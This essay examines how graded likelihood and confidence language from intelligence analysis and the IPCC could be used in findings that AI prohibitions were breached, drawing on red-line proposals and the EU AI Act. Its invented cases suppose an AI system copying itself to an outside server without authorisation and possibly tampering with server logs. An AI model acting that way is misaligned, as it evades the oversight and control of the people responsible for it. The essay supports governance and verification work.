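# Graded likelihood and confidence terms in findings that an AI prohibition was breached

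## AI prohibitions and what a breach finding must establish

A breach finding is a published conclusion by an investigating or deciding body on whether someone broke a prohibition. Most AI prohibitions are recent, and many exist only as proposals. A body can publish its finding as a binary verdict, breach or no breach, as a court does, or as a graded statement of how likely a breach is and how good the evidence for that judgment is. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have for decades written graded statements in calibrated language, a fixed set of terms with published definitions. Whether that language suits accusations about AI depends first on how the prohibitions are worded, because the wording determines which facts an investigator has to establish.

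### Proposed red lines

A red line is a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use, intended to hold without exception. The best-known campaign for such rules is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it, asking governments for an international agreement, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular red line, but its examples include bans on giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, on AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and on AI systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation.

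Some of these rules ban uses of AI and others ban behaviours, a distinction made in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. A ban on a use applies to people. For example, nobody may use AI for mass surveillance, whatever the system is capable of. A ban on a behaviour applies to the system's design, and the system must never do the forbidden thing even when a user asks for it. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, bans on uses would typically be enforced through penalties after the fact, like other limits on human conduct, while bans on behaviours may also need design requirements before release. A case under a behaviour ban is likely to be harder to investigate, since the accused developer may never have chosen, or even known about, what its system did.

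Many lists of AI prohibitions include unauthorised self-copying, but their wording differs in ways that affect what a breach finding must establish. The ban comes first in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under that statement, a system must not be capable of copying or upgrading itself without people's explicit approval and help. The World Economic Forum version forbids the act of making copies. An investigator could therefore establish a breach of the IDAIS ban from laboratory tests alone, even if no copy ever left the lab, but would have to show that a copy was made to establish a breach of the World Economic Forum ban.

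The IDAIS signatories want developers to demonstrate in advance that their systems will not cross the red lines. If a treaty required this, a developer could be in breach for failing to produce the demonstration. That failure would be much easier to establish than a past event on someone else's computer.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Some AI prohibitions are already law. Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans practices including subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character, with unfair consequences for them) and some real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition in public places. The ban on biometric identification has exceptions for police work, so not everything in Article 5 is a red line in the strict sense.

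The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

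A finding under the intimate-images rule has to establish several separate facts, which lawyers call elements. The material must be realistic and show an identifiable person who did not consent. The accuser must also connect the material to the system. They can do this by showing that the system was intended to produce it, or that the design made such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. According to Radel-Cormann, the prohibition also covers systems that lack "reasonable and adequate safety measures" against such output. An investigator can check whether a picture shows a real woman who never agreed to it, but whether a safety measure was adequate is a different sort of question, discussed below.

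### Who can decide on a breach today

In the EU, regulators can find that an AI prohibition was breached. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each member state, apply Article 5 to most systems and can impose fines, which companies can challenge in court. The 2026 changes centralised enforcement for certain general-purpose systems in the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The Office's enforcement powers kept their start date of 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The AI Act also applies to providers based outside the EU if they sell into it, so an American or Chinese developer can be found in breach.

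Where such laws don't apply, the company itself is often the main judge of whether it committed a breach. Several leading developers have published frameworks naming capabilities at which they would halt or restrict a model, and the developers decide whether a model has reached those capabilities. Outside evaluators and government institutes investigate real incidents, but they have no authority to rule that anyone broke an international prohibition.

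No international body has that power either. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* acknowledges that there is no single global authority for AI. It suggests a treaty, national regulators to carry it out, and a technical verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. With less than a month before its deadline, governments have agreed to none of this. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, but GDN Online reported that its organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty.

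In the most prominent recent move, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management, with independent and credible oversight, "within the next year" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported a milder request from the same day, that states "begin discussions". It also listed the proposed contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. The list contains no prohibitions and no procedure for ruling on a breach, though independent evaluation could eventually supply evidence for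 a breach finding.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and he pointed to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a source of shared evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The panel is the closest the UN has to a body that could write graded statements about AI. So far it has assessed science, which is a different task from assessing accusations.

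A treaty may not follow soon. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year timetable. AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. Two days before the Barbados summit, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Diplomats have worked on the subject for over a decade, but the talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a result.

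In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records broad agreement among them that gradual steps through existing laws, procurement rules and coalitions were more practical than waiting for a treaty. Many also warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification. This suggests that early breach findings will come from national and European regulators applying different rules, and that the international finding often imagined in discussions of this subject is still hypothetical.

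### The two forms of finding

After investigating an accusation, a body could report its finding as a binary verdict, such as "The developer breached the treaty," or as a graded statement, such as "It is likely that the developer breached the treaty. Confidence in this judgment is medium." In the graded statement, "likely" is a likelihood term, which stands for a published range of probabilities, and "medium" is a confidence level, which rates how well evidence and reasoning support the judgment.

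Most of the experience with graded likelihood and confidence terms comes from two sources. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research for governments. The other is the national intelligence estimate, the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question that matters to policymakers.

The probability that an AI system breached a prohibition, for example by copying itself, is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly the available evidence supports the accusation for someone who holds that evidence. It does not describe any chance in the event itself, which has already either happened or not. One way to give the number a definite meaning is through a choice between bets. An investigator who puts a breach at 0.65 should be equally happy with a prize that pays out if there was a breach and the same prize paying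 out if a ball drawn blind from a bag of 65 red and 35 white balls is red. Two investigators with different evidence can hold different probabilities without either being mistaken, and finding another log file can change an investigator's probability.

Some statisticians reserve "probability" for events that repeat, such as coin tosses, and think it is meaningless to give a probability that one particular company broke one particular rule. Graded breach statements need the broader sense, which also covers single events. They can still be checked across many cases for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the judgments prove true. Of a hundred claims that a body rates at 0.65, about 65 should be correct. For AI breaches this check will be weak for years, because there will be few cases and the truth in some of them may never be known.

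### An invented case of self-copying

The following case is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A treaty bans AI systems that copy themselves to outside computers without authorisation. Files that make up an AI model appear on a server with no connection to any AI company, and a government accuses the developer it believes trained the model. A breach requires three elements to hold.

- **Copying.** An AI system copied itself to the outside computer. The investigators put this at 0.95. A person might have moved the files by hand.
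- **Attribution.** This developer's system did it. Given that the copying happened, they put this at 0.85. The system might have been another company's, built on similar components.
- **Lack of authorisation.** Nobody authorised it. Given both of the other elements, they put this at 0.80. An employee might have approved the transfer and left no record.

The probability of a breach is the product of the three:

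0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.646, or about 0.65.

The multiplication is valid because each probability is conditional on the preceding elements being true. The 0.85 is the probability of attribution given that copying occurred, and the probability of both is lower, about 0.81. Investigators could get a badly wrong result if they estimated each element separately and multiplied the estimates as if the elements were unrelated. For instance, if a single server log is the main evidence for both the copying and the attribution, a forged log would undermine both.

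The same numbers also show where the remaining probability lies.

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| No AI system copied itself | 0.05 |
| A system copied itself, but it was not this developer's | 0.14 |
| The developer's system copied itself, with authorisation | 0.16 |
| The developer's system copied itself, without authorisation (breach) | 0.65 |

Although each element looks strong by itself, there is about one chance in three that the developer is innocent of the charge. A news report that gave only the 0.95 would make the case look much stronger than it is. The breakdown also helps investigators decide what to do next. Complete certainty about the copying would raise the total only to 0.68. If interviews with staff raised the authorisation element from 0.80 to 0.95, the total would reach 0.77, so the interviews are the better use of the next month. Whether 0.65 is enough to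 rule against the developer depends on the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker treats a fact as established.

### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the rule

The numbers so far all measure uncertainty about what happened. But if the files on the server turned out to be a smaller model that the developer's system had trained to imitate itself, the investigators would also have to decide whether that model was a copy. The IDAIS statement would cover it if its abilities were similar or greater. The invented treaty uses only the word "copy", so the investigators could be almost certain of every fact and still not know whether there was a breach.

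Doubt about whether an AI prohibition was breached can be about the facts or about what the rule means. A disagreement is about the facts if a complete and accurate recording of everything that happened would end it. If sensible people could watch the whole recording and still disagree, they disagree about what the rule means, and no likelihood term for the facts can express that.

Existing texts leave plenty of room for disagreement about what a rule covers. IDAIS would forbid AI systems to "unduly" increase their power and influence, and Article 5 now depends partly on which safety measures count as reasonable. The World Economic Forum contributors concede that even advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. At the London meeting, The Future Society recorded doubts about both the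 rule and the facts in a single discussion of manipulation by AI. Participants could not settle what should count as "material" manipulation, and they saw no easy way to prove that a system had caused a particular person's psychological harm.

Better drafting can reduce the problem. The OECD-hosted essay proposes setting one boundary for definitely acceptable behaviour and another for definitely unacceptable behaviour, then using analysis and case studies to narrow the grey area between them. According to the essay, self-replication is easier to define clearly in technical terms than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions. That seems right, but the smaller-model example suggests that some grey area will remain even for self-replication.

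Lawyers can estimate how a court will rule on a legal question, but combining that estimate with the probability of the facts makes the resulting figure harder to use. Suppose the treaty's "authorisation" could mean any approval by a member of staff, or only written approval for the specific transfer. On the looser reading, the probability of a breach stays at 0.65. On the stricter reading, informal approval would not count, so the investigators might raise the probability of the last element to 0.95, and that of the breach to 0.77. If lawyers thought the two readings equally likely, the average would be 0.71, but a reader who saw only that number could not tell whether the case needed more evidence or a legal ruling. Investigators do better to publish both figures, each with its reading, and leave the choice of reading to the treaty's parties or a tribunal.

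## Likelihood terms and the probabilities they stand for

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80 and another 80 to 20.

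Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which is the origin of most later scales of likelihood terms. With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent had decided that analysts should use "possible" only for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. They should never attach an adjective to it. For everything else the two wanted a few terms tied to numbers. They first took eleven phrases and tried to put odds on each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers and kept five bands:

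- **Almost certain:** 93%, give or take about 6
- **Probable:** 75%, give or take about 12
- **Chances about even:** 50%, give or take about 10
- **Probably not:** 30%, give or take about 10
- **Almost certainly not:** 7%, give or take about 5

Kent meant the scale to cover existing facts as well as forecasts. In the essay's opening example, a briefing officer says that a newly photographed airfield is "almost certainly" military, because every aircraft on it is military and the buildings look like those at known bases. The officer is about 90% sure. A finding that an AI system copied itself is also a judgment about an existing fact, based on evidence.

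A treaty body would also face some of the drafting problems in Kent's essay. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, then "we believe it is likely" would mean 56%, which no writer intends. Kent's answer was that only "likely" should express the odds. He was less sure how to describe a 30% chance of something serious. "Unlikely" is correct, but readers will probably find it more reassuring than the writer meant.

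Many of Kent's colleagues resisted the scale. Kent called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians". They replied that the scale gave language a false precision, and that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning. Kent admitted the second point and gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. Vague terms stayed in use, sometimes with serious consequences. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

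### The 1976 trial of percentages

In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried putting numerical probabilities into its reports. Analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was correct and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. Senior Pentagon officials, especially Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, had complained for years about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the DIA's director that May, wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reconstructs the trial from declassified files and interviews.

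The DIA then surveyed 750 readers of one of the report series, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, and few liked the letters. The 17% who replied may have been mainly readers who were already interested. From July 1976 the agency put percentages on every major judgment in that series and dropped the letters. It continued this until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for about two more years.

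Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the practice ended, but the departure of its sponsors seems to have mattered a great deal. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Few others missed the practice. When researchers interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence for a 1977 study, nobody cited the numerical ratings as an example to follow. Some analysts thought that a percentage made a hunch look like a measurement. One who had written for the series blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track how often its judgments proved right. A treaty body that wanted to publish percentages could avoid some of these problems by writing the percentages into its rules and recording its accuracy from the first case.

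### Three scales in current use

US intelligence analysts must now use a fixed scale when they express a likelihood in words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, set out the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the IPCC's scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the "probability yardstick" that British analysts use.

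| US directive | IPCC | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% | Likely: about 55–75% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
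| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% |

The directive also allows a second set of words for the same bands, such as "probable" for "likely", but discourages analysts from mixing the two sets. IPCC authors may also use three additional terms: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

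The directive's bands meet without overlapping, so any probability from 1% to 99% has one term, except on a boundary, and each term sets both a minimum and a maximum. Most of the IPCC's terms overlap. "Likely" means at least 66%, with no maximum, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". An IPCC author who was 97% sure of something could correctly call it "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also describe the boundaries as "fuzzy", so a value slightly below 66% might count as "likely" too.

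The British bands have gaps between them, for example from 75% to 80%. The gaps cause little trouble for analysts who think in steps of five percentage points, because every multiple of five except 50% falls inside a band. British analysts who think an accusation is exactly as likely to be true as false have no term for this and would have to say so in their own words.

The UK Government and the IPCC also give different guidance on using numbers. The UK Government prefers words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data and because a figure might look too precise. The IPCC prefers a numerical range, such as 90–95%, whenever authors have enough information to give one.

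### The self-copying case on each scale

The three scales have different terms for the probabilities in the invented self-copying case, where each element's probability is conditional on the elements above it holding.

| Judgment | Probability | US directive | IPCC | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copied itself | 0.95 | Very likely or almost certain | Very likely | Almost certain |
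| It was this developer's system | 0.85 | Very likely | Likely | Highly likely |
| Nobody authorised it | 0.80 | Likely or very likely | Likely | Highly likely |
| The developer breached the treaty | 0.65 | Likely | About as likely as not | Likely |

At a probability of 0.65, the treaty body would announce that a breach is "likely" on the directive's scale, but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's main table, where 0.65 falls just short of "likely". The developer could accept the IPCC wording much more easily. The accusing government would point out that "more likely than not" is also accurate, and that 0.65 is close enough to a fuzzy boundary to count as "likely". All three phrases are defensible, so the parties could argue about the wording even if they agreed about the evidence.

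A small change in the evidence can also change the term. Complete certainty about the copying would raise the probability of a breach only to 0.68, but the IPCC term would change from "about as likely as not" to "likely". If the staff interviews raised that probability to 0.77, the directive's term would still be "likely", although the probability that the developer is innocent would have fallen by about a third. Any scale with boundaries has this problem. It becomes serious if a treaty attaches a penalty to a particular term, because investigators would then face pressure to move an estimate by a percentage point or two.

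A treaty body also has to expect evidence from agencies that use their own scales. Suppose a US agency puts the probability of a breach at 58% and correctly reports it as "likely". If a body using the IPCC's terms repeated that word, it would raise the apparent probability to at least 66% without any new evidence. The body should ask for the numerical probability behind every term it borrows.

Verbal terms are especially risky for the separate elements of a breach, because readers can't multiply them as they can numbers. If three elements each have a probability of 0.80, the top of the directive's band for "likely", the probability of a breach is only 0.51, even though three "likely" elements sound like a fairly strong case. If each is at the middle of the band, the probability of a breach is 0.31, and the correct term for it is "unlikely".

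For accusations, adjoining bands seem better than the IPCC's overlapping terms. Overlapping terms would let a body under diplomatic pressure describe a breach it considers 97% probable as "likely" without breaking its own rules. With adjoining bands, that understatement would be an error that others could point out. The IPCC's terms do suit a reader who wants to know whether a probability meets a minimum, such as a standard of proof.

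### How much accuracy verbal bands lose

Critics of numerical probabilities say that the extra precision is meaningless when the judgment is subjective. Friedman and colleagues tested this claim on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the data, 1,832 people made 888,328 numerical forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

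The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal band and scored it again. Under the directive's scale, a forecast of 65% became 67.5%. If the original precision had been meaningless, this rounding would not have worsened the scores.

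| Forecasts rounded to | Increase in error, all forecasters: mean (median) | Increase in error, superforecasters: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The directive's seven bands | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bands | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two bands | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses in accuracy are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. They lost the most accuracy when rounding moved forecasts near 0% or 100%. This helps explain why the directive's scale, which has narrow bands at the ends, reduced accuracy less than seven equal bands did.

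Most forecasters would lose very little accuracy by using the directive's scale, but they would lose much more with only two or three bands. A binary verdict also has only two categories, so it would give very coarse information to anyone who later used it alone as evidence of what happened. The ability to make fine distinctions didn't depend on education or numeracy, but it was greater among people who had about an hour of training in probability or who worked in teams. A treaty body could arrange both for its investigators.

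However, all the questions were about future events. The researchers expected people to judge past and present facts at least as precisely, but they had no data on this. Breach investigators will also get less practice than the forecasters did, because they have so few cases.

*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief by a former US analyst, argues for reducing the number of bands to four, which it says would be easier to apply. The analyst says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the directive's framework, and doubts that anyone can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. The account of office practice is worth taking seriously, because a scale is useless if analysts ignore it. The argument about ability is weaker, because rounding to fewer than about six bands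 measurably reduced accuracy on the average question in the tournament.

### The proposal to use IPCC terms in AI safety

*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested that AI safety researchers use the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially when they describe risks to the public. The post argued that AI safety, like climate science, is a controversial field in which many people are honestly confused about what researchers are claiming. It presented the IPCC's terms as a natural default because the IPCC had used defined terms for about thirty years and refined them where they proved unclear.

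The strongest objection raised in *AIS terminology proposal* is that AI researchers sometimes discuss extreme probabilities, and the IPCC has no separate terms for 99.9% and 99.99%. The post proposed using numbers in such cases. The missing terms matter less for breach findings, because an investigator working from server logs and interviews will seldom have grounds to tell those two figures apart.

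Commenters on the post brought up the UK yardstick and another list of terms, each with non-overlapping ranges. Egg Syntax still leaned towards the IPCC's version, arguing that researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that it is between 56% and 70% likely. That is reasonable for a warning about future risk, where the main concern is that the danger might be large. But when a developer is accused of a breach, the upper limit of the probability matters to them as much as the lower one.

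Another commenter suggested always putting the number in brackets after the term so that nobody has to look up a table, and Egg Syntax agreed that this would often be an improvement. A treaty body could likewise write "It is likely (65%) that the developer breached the treaty." Readers would then know that the estimate is in the lower half of the directive's band, and they could see it change as new evidence came in.

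## Confidence levels and the quality of the evidence

A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence behind a probability. Without one, readers of "It is likely (65%) that the developer breached the treaty" cannot tell whether the estimate rests on one informant or on a complete set of server logs. Confidence can be high even when the probability is close to 50%. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and got heads about half the time can be very confident that the chance of heads is about a half.

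### Two findings at 65%

Two more invented cases show why the difference matters. Both concern the treaty against unauthorised self-copying, and in both the investigators put the probability of a breach at 0.65.

In the employee case, the only evidence is a former employee's statement that the developer's system copied itself to an outside server without authorisation. Before the employee came forward, the investigators put the probability of a breach at 0.30. They now think there is an even chance that the employee is reliable. If so, there was a breach. If not, the statement tells them nothing and the probability is still 0.30. Overall:

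0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65.

In the log case, the investigators have complete server logs, which match copies kept by an independent hosting company. The logs show that the system copied itself after the transfer was approved through an administrator's account. The transfer was authorised if the administrator approved it, but was a breach if the system used the account by itself. The company has records of 200 transfers between its own machines that left the same trace, and it later established the cause of each. The system had acted alone in 130 of them (65%).

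In the employee case, investigators who have another month should spend it checking the employee's story, for instance whether this person had access to the system at the time. This could move the probability to nearly 1 or back to 0.30, so a ruling now would be premature. They should also order the developer to preserve its logs. In the log case, more evidence of the same kind would change the estimate little. If the company found records of 200 more transfers and the system had acted alone in 120 of those, the estimate would fall only to 0.625. The investigators need a different kind of evidence, such as door records showing whether the administrator was in the building. If no such evidence exists, waiting is pointless, and whoever decides the case should apply the standard of proof to the estimate of 0.65.

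A confession from the administrator would change the estimate in the log case at once, even though confidence in it is high. So a confidence level is only a rough guide to the next step, and a finding should also name the evidence that could change the estimate. ODNI asks US intelligence analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter their uncertainty.

### How IPCC authors assign a confidence level

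Mastrandrea and colleagues give IPCC authors a procedure that amounts to five steps:

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of it point the same way.
2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high. For the IPCC this mainly means how far the scientific literature concurs.
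3. Combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula. More evidence and more agreement should go with more confidence, but authors can assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they publish only the two ratings.
4. Decide whether to state a likelihood. For an event, authors need enough information to determine a probability, and their confidence should be high or very high. They can then leave the confidence level unstated.
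5. Write the traceable account, a description in the chapter of how they evaluated the evidence and agreement, including their assumptions and how they reconciled different lines of evidence.

Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion starts. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. A treaty body needs the same rule, because readers can't tell from "50%" alone whether investigators had a great deal of evidence or none.

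A treaty body would have to redefine agreement, because there is no scientific literature on a single incident. It could ask whether independent sources support the same conclusion, or whether separate teams of investigators reach it. In the employee case there is only one source, and that would still be true if five newspapers repeated the story. The evidence is limited and confidence is low, so under the IPCC's rules the investigators could not publish "likely" or "65%". In the log case they could publish a probability, preferably as a range of about 58–72% to reflect the uncertainty from having only 200 past transfers.

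The IPCC's rules would also bar investigators from pairing "likely" with medium confidence. This protects the accused from a weakly supported probability, but it also hides the investigators' view that a breach is more likely than not. IPCC authors don't always follow this rule. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes a 2013 medium-confidence finding that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C. For accusations, it seems better to publish both the likelihood and the confidence level, since governments will ask for the odds anyway.

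When one finding depends on another, IPCC authors should evaluate and report the certainty of each separately. This rule suits breach findings very well because the elements of a breach depend on each other in this way. Investigators might have high confidence that a system copied itself but low confidence that nobody authorised the copying. Confidence in the overall finding should then usually be low too.

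IPCC confidence levels used to have numerical meanings. In the guidance for the 2007 assessment, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that authors stop using the scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC kept the names of the levels but dropped the numbers, according to IPCC's *Annex A* (2017). Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

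The council's objection also applies to vaguely worded AI prohibitions, such as the proposed ban on systems that "unduly" increase their influence. A low confidence level would be the wrong way to express doubt about what such a rule means, because better evidence would not resolve that doubt.

### The US rule of separate sentences

US intelligence analysts may state both a likelihood and a confidence level, but ODNI forbids them to put the two in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the developer likely breached the treaty" would break the rule. A hurried reader might think a breach is highly probable, when the analysts are highly confident only that it is somewhat more probable than not.

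The rule arose from senior officials' complaints that such sentences were confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the people who wrote the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's products to separate the two statements. ODNI extended the rule to all the agencies in 2015.

Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences doesn't help much if nobody has defined "high confidence". This was a central complaint in a 2019 paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University, the US intelligence agencies' own college, which ODNI (2024) released under a freedom of information request. They found that the 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state confidence levels but did not define them, and that the 2015 revision had not ended the confusion. Most agencies used the same three levels, high, moderate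 and low, but had different criteria for them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them.

Two agencies could therefore assign different confidence levels to identical evidence. In the log case, an agency that looked mainly at sources might assign high confidence, while one that also considered deception might choose "moderate" because a capable AI system could have tampered with the logs. The university's researchers also noticed that most products seemed to default to "moderate", and a rating that rarely changes gives readers little information. They discussed improving the guidance, rebuilding the concept, replacing it or doing nothing, and called for more study before anyone chose among these options.

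ODNI has amended the directive since then, but the current text doesn't define the three levels. It lists only what confidence "may be based on": the logic and evidence behind a judgment (including the quantity and quality of sources) and the analysts' understanding of the topic. A treaty body that adopted the separation rule would have to write its own definitions.

### Whether the two scales can be separated

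The paper released by ODNI calls probability and confidence "separate but not separable", because the same factors matter for both. In its example of two imaginary countries, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and that confidence is moderate, but writing that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and that confidence is low would be nonsensical.

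In the employee case, for example, the investigators would have to be about 93% sure that the employee was reliable to reach a probability of 0.95 on the employee's word alone (0.93 + 0.07 × 0.30 = 0.95). If they trusted the employee that much, low confidence would make no sense. A probability near the middle of the scale can rest on either strong or weak evidence, so confidence levels are most informative there. Many disputed accusations are likely to fall in that range.

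IPCC authors disagree about how the likelihood and confidence scales relate. In interviews with 14 people, mostly authors, who had worked on two special reports published in 2019, most treated the scales as distinct. They took a likelihood from a model or statistical analysis, and used confidence to express their own judgment of how far to trust it. But one author thought "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar amounts of trust, with the first suited to qualitative evidence and the second to numbers. Another team had numerical projections for glaciers but chose "medium confidence" over a likelihood term because the models were fairly simple. Only two of the 14 had experience of the IPCC's physical science reports, which use likelihood terms most, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common each reading is.

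The choice of reading matters in practice for an accused developer. The 0.65 in the employee case already accounts for doubt about the employee, but a reader who sees "65%, low confidence" and takes the 65% to be the raw result of an analysis will probably discount it again. A treaty body can prevent this by stating in every finding that its probabilities already account for doubts about the evidence.

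The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed a mathematical link between the scales, in which more confidence goes with a wider range of probabilities. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critical reply to them, describes the method. Assessors start with several estimates of the probability and sort them into tiers by plausibility. The range covered by the top tier gets a fairly low confidence level. Adding the next tier can only widen the range, and the wider range gets a higher confidence level.

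In the employee case, the investigators might think the chance that the employee is reliable is most plausibly between 40% and 60%, but be unwilling to rule out anything from 10% to 90%. The corresponding probabilities of a breach are 58–72% and 37–93%. They could report the narrow range with low confidence and the wide range with high confidence without contradicting themselves. In the log case, they could report 58–72% with high confidence. If any probability above 50% met the standard of proof, a tribunal would see that the log case meets it with high confidence and the employee case does not.

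*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects to this model because IPCC authors seldom have a suitable set of estimates to sort, and nobody has a principled way to rank estimates that are all consistent with the same evidence. It adds that the model's confidence levels cannot measure the amount of evidence, because the narrow and wide ranges rest on the same evidence. The shortage of estimates is less serious for breach findings, since investigators can produce a set by varying one or two assumptions, such as the employee's reliability. The ranking problem remains, because choosing 40–60% was a judgment call. The ranges are still worth publishing if the traceable account states the assumptions behind them.

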